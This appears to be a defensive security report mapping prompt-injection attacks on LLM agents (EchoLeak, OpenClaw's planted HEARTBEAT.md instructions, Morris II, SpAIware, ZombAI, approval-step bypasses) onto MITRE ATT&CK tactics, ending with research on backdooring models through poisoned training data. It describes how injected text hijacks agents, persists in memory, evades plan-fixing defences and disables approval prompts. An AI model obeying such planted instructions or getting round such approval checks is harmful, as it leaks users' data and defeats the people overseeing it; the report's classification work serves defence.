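Step 4 matches no ATT&CK technique, although the attack would have failed without this step. ATT&CK describes what adversaries do, and at this step the adversary did nothing. Copilot searched the employee's mail, as it is designed to do. OWASP and NIST classify weaknesses and safeguards, so Reddy and Gujral can match the retrieval to OWASP's "Excessive Agency" and to NIST's control on least privilege, the rule that software should have no more access than it needs.

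The gap therefore follows from ATT&CK's purpose, but it still matters to anyone who uses the mapping to plan defences. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' emails apart from internal documents, as one of several fixes, and a reader could not infer this from the ATT&CK labels alone. An analyst can describe the retrieval in the procedure text for T1698.

ATT&CK also has no specific label for using the employee's permissions. Valid Accounts (T1078) seems similar, but it covers an adversary who abuses a login, and this attacker never logged in.

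Attacks that fit the same label may also leave different evidence. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an email with visually hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that this request came from the AI provider's servers, so it could be missing from the records of the victim's browser and computer. In EchoLeak, the victim's own chat window requested the image. An investigator would therefore have to look in different places, even though the two attacks could share the labels for steps 5 and 7.

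Both attacks were researchers' demonstrations, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product that companies were using. MITRE's rule for contributions is stricter, so EchoLeak could not have justified a new technique, though analysts can still map it.

### OpenClaw: a web page that took over an agent

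OpenClaw is a personal assistant that can connect to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands on the computer that hosts it, so an attacker who controls the model's output can run commands there as well as leak data through an answer.

In February 2026, researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, showed how a web page could take control of the AI assistant OpenClaw. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants Like OpenClaw* describes the attack, and MITRE included it in ATLAS as part of a wider investigation of OpenClaw. According to *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, the page contained an indirect prompt injection that made OpenClaw silently run a malicious script. The script planted instructions that would become part of OpenClaw's future system prompts, the standing instructions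 at the start of its context. From then on, the attacker could send OpenClaw new commands.

According to HiddenLayer, the planted instructions were in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that OpenClaw checks regularly for tasks. They made OpenClaw wait for orders from the attacker's server. MITRE (2026) adds that the web page abused OpenClaw's control tokens, the markers that structure the text a model receives.

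| Step | What happened | v20 technique | Fit | What the label omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers prepared a web page | Stage Capabilities (T1608), Resource Development | Good | The payload was text for a model |
| 2 | OpenClaw read the page | Drive-by Compromise (T1189), Initial Access | Partial | The attack needed no flaw in a browser |
| 3 | The model followed the page's instructions | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), Execution | Good | The abuse of control tokens |
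| 4 | OpenClaw ran a script | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), Execution | Good | A model's output launched it |
| 5 | The script planted lasting instructions | Event Triggered Execution (T1546), Persistence | Weak | The planted material was text for a model |
| 6 | OpenClaw waited for orders from a server | Application Layer Protocol (T1071), Command and Control | Partial | The victim's own assistant did the work of malware |
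| 7 | OpenClaw carried out the orders | Depends on the order | Varies | How each order reached the model |

This attack is easier to map than EchoLeak because more of it happened in places that ATT&CK already covered. A script ran, a file changed and a machine contacted a hostile server. An analyst who knew nothing about language models could find all three events and correctly label at least the script and the contact with the server.

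The table is less detailed than MITRE's own record. PromptRiskDB lists 18 steps and 17 techniques for the ATLAS case, and its tags include the Discovery tactic, but the short summary describes no discovery step. An analyst who works only from a summary will therefore produce a mapping with gaps caused by the summary rather than by ATT&CK.

### Where two analysts could differ on OpenClaw

Drive-by Compromise (T1189), the candidate technique for step 2, normally means that a person visits a web page and the page attacks the browser. Here an agent read the page, and its browser, if it used one, worked correctly. An analyst might still accept T1189 because hostile content on a website gave the attacker a way in, or might leave Initial Access empty and start with T1698. Accepting T1189 is better because it records how the text arrived, but the analyst should explain in the procedure how this case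 differs from a normal drive-by compromise.

Steps 3 and 4 could be mapped as one step or two. An analyst who sees the script in the computer's logs may record only T1059 and never ask why OpenClaw ran it. Both techniques belong in the mapping because, although they fall under the same tactic, they have different causes and need different fixes. Blocking the script would not stop OpenClaw from following a different instruction on the next web page.

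Several techniques could describe step 5, but none fits well. Event Triggered Execution covers code that the system runs when a certain event occurs. Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) is also plausible, because OpenClaw reads HEARTBEAT.md at regular intervals. But both techniques are about getting a computer to run code, whereas the file contains text that a model has to read and follow.

A similar attack shows how much the choice of technique depends on the details. In Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, researchers altered SOUL.md, another of OpenClaw's context files, and used scheduled tasks to reinforce the change. If those tasks run in the operating system's scheduler, T1053 fits them well, though it still doesn't cover the altered file. Zenity Labs also created a backdoor by connecting OpenClaw to a chat account that the attacker controlled. This resembles Cloud Application Integration (T1671),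 a Persistence technique in which an adversary connects an application to a victim's cloud service. All three methods gave the attacker lasting control of the same product, yet a careful analyst could file them under three different techniques.

For step 6, T1071 describes the connection to the server, assuming that OpenClaw used an ordinary protocol such as HTTP. An analyst who focuses on the software might instead choose Remote Access Tools (T1219), which covers legitimate remote-control programs that adversaries misuse. OpenClaw was a legitimate program that the attacker used to control a machine remotely, but remote control is not its main purpose, so T1071 fits better.

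It is unclear whether either of the two prompt injection techniques applies to step 7. The first instruction reached the model indirectly, through a web page. Later orders came from the attacker's server to an agent that was already waiting for them. One analyst might record Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) again, because the model still read the orders in outside content. Another might record Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), because the attacker now had a channel to the model. A third might see no further injection, because the model was following what had become its standing instructions. Under the third reading, which is the simplest, analysts record the injection as the way in and map each later order by its effect, as they already do with commands sent to ordinary malware.

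### The steps of OpenClaw that have no label

The main gap is the change to the system prompt. ATT&CK can describe the script that wrote to the file and the later contact with the server. The text that connects these steps changes the model's behavior every time the software loads it, and no technique under Persistence describes that. T1546 is a placeholder, so an analyst could reasonably leave the technique blank and record only the tactic.

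The abuse of control tokens also has no technique of its own. T1698 covers the result, whether the attacker used forged tokens or a polite request. The difference matters to OpenClaw's developers, who can try to strip control tokens from incoming text but cannot strip every persuasive sentence. However, the distinction may be too fine for ATT&CK, which sorts attacks by behaviour. The analyst can record it in the procedure.

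A flat list of techniques also loses the connections between steps. It contains T1698 and T1059 but doesn't show that one led to the other. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense designed the Attack Flow format to record such connections. An Attack Flow file for this case, also titled *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, lists HiddenLayer as the actor and OpenClaw as the target. HiddenLayer is a security company, so PromptRiskDB labels the case an exercise.

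### The same attacks before version 20

ATT&CK was at v18 when HiddenLayer demonstrated its attack in February 2026. The next table compares the v18 and v20 labels for the most important steps.

| Step | v18 | v20 |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: the email arrives | T1566 | T1566 |
| EchoLeak: the model follows the email | T1059 by analogy, or nothing | T1698 |
| EchoLeak: the data leaves | T1567 | T1567, or the reported entry for AI agents |
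| OpenClaw: the model follows the web page | T1059 by analogy, or nothing | T1698 |
| OpenClaw: the agent runs a script | T1059 | T1059 |
| OpenClaw: the script plants instructions | T1546, loosely | T1546, loosely |
| OpenClaw: the agent waits for orders | T1071 | T1071 |

Version 20 makes the bigger difference to the mapping of EchoLeak, because T1698 prevents two misunderstandings that v18 could have caused. With v18, a strict analyst would have gone straight from a phishing email to the collection of data, without explaining how one caused the other. A reader would probably have assumed that the employee opened an attachment or gave away her password. A more flexible analyst could have filled the gap with T1059, but a reader would then have looked for a script that never existed.

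Version 19 would not have helped, because its only mention of prompt injection concerned invisible characters, and the EchoLeak email used readable sentences.

Even the v18 mapping of the OpenClaw attack would have described a recognisable intrusion, with a hostile web page, a script, a foothold and a connection to the attacker's server. It would have been mostly correct, and a defender could have acted on it, but it would have left out the prompt injection that caused the intrusion. If an analyst had used T1059 for both the injection, which was an English sentence, and the real script, anyone who later removed duplicates from the list would have deleted the only trace of the injection. Version 20 has separate techniques for the two.

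The improvement in mapping the end of EchoLeak is less certain, because it rests on 三村's report of an entry for information that leaves through AI agents. In Rees's matrix, seven of the nine additions in v20 are in the columns from Reconnaissance to Defense Impairment, which leaves two for the columns on credentials, data theft and damage. This is consistent with 三村's report, which mentions two additions of that kind, the one for AI agents and another for the theft of app-specific passwords.

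Version 20 of ATT&CK does not change the mapping of the instructions that HiddenLayer planted in HEARTBEAT.md. A defender who reinstalled the computer's other software but restored that file from a backup would give the attacker control again, and a defender guided by the closest ATT&CK technique would still search for code.

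## Which tactics fit attacks through agents, and which strain?

The mappings of EchoLeak and OpenClaw were accurate for some steps and loose for others, and other attacks on agents show a similar pattern. ATT&CK works well when the agent performs an ordinary action on an ordinary system, such as reading a file or sending data to a server. It works less well when the attack changes what a model will do or whose instructions it follows.

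A tactic fits an attack only if its definition covers the attacker's goal and at least one of its techniques describes the method well enough to show a defender where to look. Often the goal matches, but the nearest technique describes a different method, which leaves different evidence. An analyst can still use the tactic, but the label loses information about the method. In a few cases, the goal doesn't match either.

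### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, coded 36 attacks on language-model applications from February 2023 to January 2026. This is the paper behind the "promptware" scheme of Schneier and others. It defines promptware as prompts that behave like malware by abusing an application's context, permissions and functions. The scheme has seven stages:

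1. Initial Access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege Escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do something that its training or the developer's instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt makes the model find out which files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive beyond a single run, in the application's memory or in a document that it will retrieve again.
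5. Command and Control: the application keeps fetching new instructions from the internet.
6. Lateral Movement: the instructions reach other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on Objective: the attacker steals data, commits fraud or runs code.

The stage names come mostly from ATT&CK and the older kill chains, but some have different meanings here. Reconnaissance happens after the attacker has gained access, so it would count as Discovery in ATT&CK. Evasion has no stage of its own because the authors treat it as part of the others. They say that attackers may skip, merge or reorder stages.

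This table counts the cases that reached each stage:

| Stage | 2023 (3 cases) | 2024 (12 cases) | 2025 to January 2026 (21 cases) | Total (36 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Privilege Escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and Control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral Movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
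| Actions on Objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Four or more stages | 0 | 7 | 15 | 22 |

The counts follow the paper's case-by-case coding. Its prose is less consistent, with 21 attacks of four or more stages in the abstract and 15 in the introduction. No attack reached more than five stages.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. The change from 2023 is clear, but it rests on only three cases from that year. The trend after that is weaker, as 58% of the 2024 cases and 71% of the later ones had four or more stages. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, and researchers who want attention have a reason to publish elaborate attacks. Over the same period, applications gained memory and more tools, which made the later stages possible.

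Most of the 36 cases are researchers' demonstrations, so they are useful for testing whether ATT&CK can describe an attack but poor for estimating how often criminals use one. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported in August that OWASP still ranked prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications.

### Reconnaissance and Resource Development

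Both tactics fit, because the attacker has not yet interacted with the agent. In one of the ATLAS case studies that PromptRiskDB copies, owners of ClawdBot, since renamed OpenClaw, had left its control interfaces exposed. Through these interfaces, an intruder could access credentials and run commands. An attacker can search for them as for any other exposed service, and ATT&CK covers such searches under Active Scanning (T1595). Finding out which assistant a company uses is also ordinary research.

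ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, is a good example of Resource Development. According to Brodt and colleagues, Agentforce trusted a list of approved domains, one of which had expired. Researchers bought that domain for $5 and used it to receive customer data. ATT&CK has a precise entry for the purchase, Acquire Infrastructure: Domains (T1583.001). A company could prevent this step by checking its approved domains for expired registrations, which requires no knowledge of language models.

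### Initial Access through a permitted route

Initial Access is harder to apply, because the attacker's text often arrives through a channel that the company deliberately opened to outsiders and that works as intended. In ForcedLeak, the attacker used a web form for sales enquiries. In GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, the attacker only had to share a document or a calendar invitation.

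MITRE defines Initial Access in ATT&CK as trying to get into "your network". The attacker's text did enter the company's systems through the web form, but so does every genuine enquiry. ATLAS defines the tactic as trying to gain access to "the AI system", which better describes what the attacker achieved. Brodt and colleagues define the stage more precisely, as ending when the text reaches the model's context. By their definition, a form that no agent processes gives the attacker no access.

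The Initial Access tactic only partly fits attacks that reach an agent through an email or a web form. The nearest technique is Phishing (T1566) for an email and Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) for a web form. Both show an investigator where the text came in, but Phishing implies that an employee was deceived and Exploit Public-Facing Application implies that the form had a flaw, though neither may be true.

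ATT&CK fits better when a person has to do something. In Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, the attacker put the prompt in a link's URL, and the victim submitted it with one click. This is an ordinary malicious link, and ATT&CK already covers both sending and clicking one.

Some attackers don't need Initial Access. An August 2024 attack on Slack AI used a message in a public channel to extract data from private ones, and anyone who can post in a company's Slack workspace already has an account there.

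### Supply chain compromise

Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), also under Initial Access, fits well because agents get many of their abilities from components that other people write. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents discover and use outside services. In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a malicious MCP server could steal a user's conversation history. A company that installs such a server has the same problem as one that installs a malicious software library.

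Unlike a malicious library, which does harm when its code runs, a malicious tool may do harm through its description alone, because the software puts the description into the model's context. A code scanner would find nothing wrong with such a tool. The analyst can record T1195 for the delivery and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) for the effect.

An attacker can also use an agent to compromise someone else's software supply chain. Trail of Bits planted instructions in a GitHub issue, a public report about a piece of software, and GitHub Copilot then inserted a backdoor that could pass human review. Brodt and colleagues classify this as Lateral Movement through the supply chain. In ATT&CK, it would be a supply chain compromise of the people who later install the software. That classification is more useful to those people because it directs them to the infected version.

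### Credential Access and Discovery

Agents need passwords and access keys to use their tools, and often store them in configuration files. In October 2025 MITRE added a technique to ATLAS for stealing credentials from an agent's configuration. ATT&CK's Unsecured Credentials (T1552) already describes this theft, since a key in an agent's settings file is no different from a key in any other file. Tech Jack Solutions recommends the same technique for agents with broad cloud permissions. In AgentFlayer, an attack on the coding assistant Cursor, a ticket in the project-tracking tool Jira made the assistant hand over credentials. T1552 covers the theft, and T1698 explains why the assistant handed them over.

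The Credential Access tactic fits attacks through agents, but it matters less there than in ordinary intrusions, where intruders steal passwords because they need someone's access. An attacker who can instruct an agent already benefits from the agent's access and may never see a password.

The Discovery tactic fits attacks through agents but misses some detail. An agent that lists files on an attacker's behalf matches File and Directory Discovery (T1083). But an attacker may also want to know which tools the agent has, what knowledge its developers built in, or which events make it act. In October 2025, MITRE added three sub-techniques to ATLAS for discovering this information. The nearest ATT&CK technique is Software Discovery (T1518), but the match is imperfect because an agent's list of tools describes what the agent is allowed to do, and an attacker can get the list by asking the model.

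Discovery is also rare in the published cases. Only one of the 36, a demonstration from August 2024, used the prompt itself to explore its surroundings. In the others, the attackers already knew the product and wrote the prompt for it.

### Collection, Exfiltration and Impact

These three tactics fit best because the attacker wants what any other intruder wants, and the agent provides it through ordinary systems. By the paper's coding, 20 of the 36 attacks aimed to steal data.

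ATT&CK's entries for Collection are often very specific. Data from Information Repositories (T1213) has separate sub-techniques for customer databases, which fits ForcedLeak, and for messaging applications, which fits the attack on Slack AI. Video Capture (T1125) fits the attack in which a calendar invitation made Google Assistant start a covert video stream.

Exfiltration fits nearly as well. Brodt and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the model reads sensitive data and encodes it into output that gets past the company's controls, as happened in EchoLeak. Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) covers the route but not the encoding. The v20 entry for AI agents that 三村 reported may close part of this gap.

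The Impact tactic covers damage to systems and data, and includes Financial Theft (T1657). In a public contest in November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent named Freysa to give up the $47,000 in its cryptocurrency wallet, on the 482nd attempt. In another demonstration, a prompt changed the tables in an application's database, which is Data Manipulation (T1565). Researchers also used hidden text on a web page to change what ChatGPT's search feature told its users. This roughly matches one form of T1565, which covers altering data as a system displays it to a user.

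The Impact tactic does not cover physical effects. The calendar invitation could also operate internet-connected windows, lights and heating. MITRE's matrix for industrial control systems covers physical damage, but the Enterprise matrix, which analysts would use for an office assistant, does not. ArtPrompt, which made chatbots produce harmful content, does not fit under Impact either, because it did not damage anyone's systems or data.

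### Privilege Escalation and the confused deputy

The sales manager's assistant had permission to read the contract and to send email. The stranger who wrote to her lacked both permissions, so he tricked the assistant into sending him the contract. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using permissions that the attacker lacks.

Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, described the problem in 1988 using a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so it had permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the system's billing file. The compiler let users choose a file for its debugging output. When one user chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file. The compiler wasn't meant to change it either,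 but it had permission to, and it made no distinction between writing for the system and writing for the user.

Hardy's compiler can be fixed, for example by making it check whether the user has permission to write to the chosen file. An agent is harder to fix because its context mixes text from many people, and the model has no reliable record of who is asking for what. The software that carries out the tool call receives only a request from the assistant, acting for the sales manager, to send an email.

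Browser agents make the problem worse because people stay logged in to many websites at once. Willison quotes Brave's security team, which warned that an agent asked to summarise a Reddit post could give an attacker money or private data from the user's other accounts. PolicyLayer, a vendor that keeps a database of attacks, describes a February 2025 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger hid instructions in the title of a GitHub issue. OpenAI's browser agent Operator followed them, copied a private email address from the user's logged-in Hacker News account, and leaked it by typing it into a text field.

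Privilege Escalation doesn't fit attacks through agents, although the agent's access is the reason most of these attacks are worth attempting. An outsider who controls an assistant can use its access, but, as in EchoLeak, no permissions change. A defender who searched for new administrators or altered access rights would find nothing. ATT&CK's full definition, which CISA reproduces, does support the argument that the outsider has effectively gained an account, because it includes accounts with access to a specific system or function as well as administrator accounts.

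The tactic does fit when an attack increases what the agent can do. Many coding assistants ask the user to approve a command before running it. CurXecute, an attack on Cursor, bypassed the approval step and then ran code. MITRE's Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism (T1548) covers circumventing controls that require authorisation for risky tasks, and the approval step is such a control. Tech Jack Solutions adds Escape to Host (T1611), for an agent that an attacker manipulates into breaking out of its container.

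### Is jailbreaking a form of privilege escalation?

Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no user accounts or administrator access in the conventional sense. They instead define privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities it was trained or instructed to withhold. Because a jailbreak overcomes the model's reluctance, they classify it as privilege escalation.

This classification has some merit. A model that refuses to run a command stops the attack just as a missing permission would, and getting past the refusal makes later stages possible. The classification also separates jailbreaking from prompt injection.

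A model's willingness and a system's permissions are different kinds of barrier. The operating system checks a permission every time, outside the model, so no wording changes the result. A model's refusal is a learned tendency that may hold on one attempt and fail on the next. A security team that saw "Privilege Escalation" in a report would review access rights, which a jailbreak does not change.

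Many attacks also don't need a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that access to the model's context may be enough if the attacker asks for something the model would normally do, such as forwarding a contract.

The paper codes 33 of the 36 cases as privilege escalation, but only three entries mention role-play or disguised meaning, the usual forms of jailbreaking. Ten use the label "instruction override" and twelve use "control bypass". The EchoLeak entry refers to the automatic mixing of retrieved text, which describes how the email reached the model but not how it overcame a refusal. The paper treats overriding instructions as an early form of jailbreaking, so its coding is consistent with its definition. But making a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's is also prompt injection, so one event can count as two stages.

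Leaving out the Privilege Escalation column changes the paper's main result. Only nine attacks then have four or more stages, instead of 22. They make up 25% of the cases from 2024 and 29% of the later ones, so most of the growth after 2023 disappears. Persistence and Lateral Movement, which matter more to a defender, did become somewhat more common.

### Persistence in memory

In September 2024 Rehberger showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. ChatGPT then loaded them into every later conversation and kept sending the user's data to the attacker. He called the attack SpAIware and later did the same to the coding assistant Windsurf with instructions in source code.

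MITRE's *Persistence* defines the tactic as keeping access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Malicious instructions in an agent's memory fit this definition well, because they remain after the user restarts the computer or changes her password. If the provider stores the memory on its own servers, the instructions also remain after she replaces her laptop.

The tactic therefore fits, but ATT&CK has no matching technique, as with the instructions planted in OpenClaw. Event Triggered Execution (T1546) is again the closest technique, but a defender who followed it would miss a sentence planted in a list of the user's preferences. ATLAS does have an entry for poisoning an agent's memory.

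Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. SpAIware is retrieval-independent, because the application loads the memory every time, whatever the user asks. In the retrieval-dependent form, which includes EchoLeak, the text stays in an email or shared document and takes effect only when the application retrieves it.

Nine of the 17 cases under Persistence are retrieval-dependent, and whether they qualify as Persistence under ATT&CK is debatable. An analyst would not normally record Persistence just because a phishing email is still in someone's inbox. But an employee usually falls for a phishing email once, whereas an agent may retrieve the same poisoned email every time a related question comes up. It would be reasonable to record Persistence only if the text has taken effect and can do so again. The number of cases would then depend on evidence that the published descriptions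 often lack.

Reprompt is a doubtful case of persistence for another reason. Its foothold lasted one session, but the paper defines persistence as surviving across sessions. Only six cases used the retrieval-independent form, two from 2024 and four later.

### Lateral Movement between agents

MITRE defines ATT&CK's Lateral Movement tactic as entering and controlling remote systems. Intruders usually do it with stolen passwords or software flaws. An attack on agents can spread by text alone, because one agent's output may become another agent's input.

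Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024, spread between email assistants. The attacker sent an email with instructions for the assistant, including one to copy them all into the emails it wrote. The recipients' assistants stored those emails, retrieved them later and followed the same instructions, so each infected assistant could infect several more.

Two ATT&CK techniques come close to describing how such attacks spread. Internal Spearphishing (T1534) covers messages that an intruder sends from a colleague's compromised account. It describes the route of Morris II inside a company, although no account was compromised and no recipient had to be deceived. MITRE's *Taint Shared Content* (2017) describes a technique (T1080) that suits attacks spread through shared documents or code, such as AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through programmers' code repositories. It covers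 adding malicious programs, scripts or exploit code to shared files, which then run when a user opens them, and it already applies to online office software.

T1080 shows what the nearest ATT&CK technique can leave out when an attack goes through an agent. MITRE's examples include a group that put malicious macros into Word and Excel files on shared drives. To detect the technique, MITRE advises defenders to look for suspicious file types, embedded scripts and programs that start from shared folders. A document containing a paragraph of hostile instructions in plain English would show none of these signs, and antivirus software would pass it too. Limiting how many people can write to the shared folder, one of MITRE's countermeasures, would still help.

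Both techniques assume that the attack moves from one user or system to another. In a multi-agent application, it may move between agents inside one program. For example, one agent might read web pages and pass a summary to a second agent that can send email. A hostile page can get the first agent to include instructions for the second. In October 2024 researchers demonstrated this kind of spread and called it Prompt Infection. The attacker needs this move because the first agent cannot send email. But both agents may run on the same server under the same account, in which case the attacker has not entered a remote system. ATT&CK has no suitable entry for this, so an analyst can only record T1698 once for each agent.

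It will also become harder to tell one system from several. Ferrag and colleagues describe new protocols that let agents from different makers find and instruct each other. If an agent at one company passes hostile text to an agent at another, the attack does reach a remote system, through a channel that both companies set up so their agents could communicate.

Brodt and colleagues define Lateral Movement more broadly than ATT&CK does. Four of their 11 cases are abuses of the permissions an agent has on one device or system. One of these made the coding agent Devin expose a port to the internet. That is serious, but it would fall under a different ATT&CK tactic because the attacker had not moved to another system.

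### Command and Control

Command and Control can fit an agent that fetches its own instructions, because ordinary malware does the same. Most companies block incoming connections, so an infected computer typically contacts the attacker's server at intervals to fetch commands.

The ChatGPT ZombAI attack of October 2024 planted a memory that told ChatGPT to keep checking GitHub issues for new commands, which the attacker could update at any time. ATT&CK's Web Service technique (T1102) covers intruders who pass commands through a legitimate website, and GitHub is a typical choice. Reprompt used the attacker's own server instead, so Application Layer Protocol (T1071) is the better label.

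As with ShadowLeak, the labels don't record where the traffic appears. T1102 leads a defender to look for odd connections from the company's computers to GitHub, but in the ZombAI attack the requests could come from OpenAI's servers.

So far, the model itself received the new orders in only two of the 36 attacks, ZombAI and Reprompt. Other attackers used the agent to run code, then installed ordinary malware and controlled that instead. An attack on Devin, for example, ended with the attacker installing Sliver, a widely available program for controlling compromised computers. ATT&CK's existing techniques fully describe such cases, because the agent is only the entry point.

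### Stealth, Defense Impairment and a model's refusal

Stealth leaves "defensive systems intact", in MITRE's words, while Defense Impairment stops them working or makes them untrustworthy.

Many tricks for hiding prompts belong to the Stealth tactic. In August 2024, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot stole login codes with the help of characters that a model can read but a screen doesn't display. Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) is a fair label for encoding a prompt to get it past a filter, because the filter keeps running but fails to recognise the text.

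Delayed tool invocation, a less familiar method, can get around a defense that some developers use for agents. They fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, so that the text can't add new actions. The attacker plants a condition in that text, such as an instruction to act when the user next says "thanks". The user's reply starts a new plan, and the agent then acts on what looks like her request. The calendar invitation attack on Google Assistant used this method. Two ATT&CK techniques each describe part of it. Delay Execution (T1678) covers waiting to avoid detection, and Execution Guardrails (T1480) covers malware that runs only under certain conditions.

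A jailbreak is harder to place because it fits neither Defense Impairment nor Stealth. In an ordinary network, the defence is a separate program from whatever it protects, so an intruder can either slip past it or switch it off. A model's refusal is part of the model, so the same system both screens requests and carries them out. A jailbreak makes that safeguard ineffective, which resembles Defense Impairment, but it damages nothing, and the model will refuse the next user as before. In the techniques MITRE lists under that tactic, the intruder alters or disables such things as firewalls, logs, login systems and encryption. Leaving the safeguard intact is closer to Stealth, but the attacker may make the request openly.

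Defense Impairment does fit if the attack changes a setting. An attacker who gets a coding agent to switch off its own approval prompts or logs has disabled a control, and the change will last. Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) is a good label for this because it includes modifying configuration files. The tactic could also apply to an attack on a security team's own AI, even if no setting changed. If hidden text in a suspicious email got an alert-review model to report the email as harmless, the team could no longer trust the model's reports, which would match the tactic's definition.

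### The verdicts

Some tactics appear more than once in this table because how well they fit depends on the method. The verdict on Execution comes from the discussion of the v20 techniques.

| Tactic and method | Verdict | Nearest technique | What the label loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Fits | Active Scanning (T1595) | Little |
| Resource Development | Fits | Acquire Infrastructure: Domains (T1583.001) | Little |
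| Initial Access through a malicious component | Fits | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | Whether the harm is in the code or the description |
| Initial Access through an email, form or document | Fits with loss | Phishing (T1566) or Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | The route was open to strangers |
| Execution by an agent with tools | Fits | Direct or Indirect Prompt Injection (T1699, T1698) | Little |
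| Persistence in memory | Fits with loss | Event Triggered Execution (T1546) | The foothold is text |
| Privilege Escalation by removing an approval step | Fits | Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism (T1548) | Little |
| Privilege Escalation by borrowing the agent's permissions | No fit | None | The confused deputy |
| Stealth, by hiding or delaying a prompt | Fits with loss | Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) or Delay Execution (T1678) | The disguise may be for a model |
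| Defense Impairment, by changing settings or logs | Fits | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | Little |
| Defense Impairment, by overcoming a refusal | No fit | None | The safeguard is part of the model |
| Credential Access | Fits | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Little |
| Discovery | Fits with loss | Software Discovery (T1518) | The agent's tools and triggers |
| Lateral Movement between users or systems | Fits with loss | Internal Spearphishing (T1534) or Taint Shared Content (T1080) | The attack spreads as plain text |
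| Lateral Movement between agents in one application | No fit | None | Which agent instructed which |
| Collection | Fits | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | That the agent did the searching |
| Command and Control | Fits with loss | Web Service (T1102) | The traffic may start at the AI provider |
| Exfiltration | Fits | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | How the model encoded the data |
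| Impact | Fits | Data Manipulation (T1565) or Financial Theft (T1657) | Physical effects |

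## Which model-level threats have no category in ATT&CK?

Model-level threats target the model itself, whereas in most of the attacks described so far, the attacker used a model to reach something else, such as a mailbox or a server. A fair test of ATT&CK against these threats needs a list from another source, because a list built from ATT&CK's own columns would contain only what ATT&CK already describes.

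NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on predictive models, which classify or score things, from attacks on generative models. It divides the first group into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and the second into supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) still lists data poisoning, evasion, privacy breaches and abuse among its subjects. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents and has a new index for attacks on them. The draft also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the previous edition used "AI", so a search for "AI" may miss it.

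NIST's taxonomy comes largely from the research literature, whereas MITRE asks for evidence that adversaries have used a method, so some mismatch is expected. The table shows the result for seven threats and omits indirect prompt injection, which ATT&CK has covered since v20.

| NIST's class or attacker's aim | Threat | Nearest v20 technique | Does it cover the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Poisoned training data and backdoors | Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) | Only if the attacker breaks into the data store |
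| Evasion | Inputs that cause misclassification | Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | Only for getting past a security filter |
| Direct prompting | Jailbreaks | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | In part |
| Direct prompting | System prompt extraction | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | The method, but not the goal |
| Privacy | Copying a model through its API | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | No |
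| Privacy | Training data recovery and membership inference | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | No |
| Availability | Inputs that run up computing cost | Application Exhaustion Flood (T1499.003) | Mostly |

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model reproduces patterns in its training examples. Someone who controls a few of those examples can add a pattern of their own. If that pattern depends on a trigger, such as a rare word, the model has a backdoor and behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

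Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the long-held assumption among researchers that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, aiming to make them produce gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger word, then a run of random tokens.

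With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work reliably. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. So the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with model size, at least in this range.

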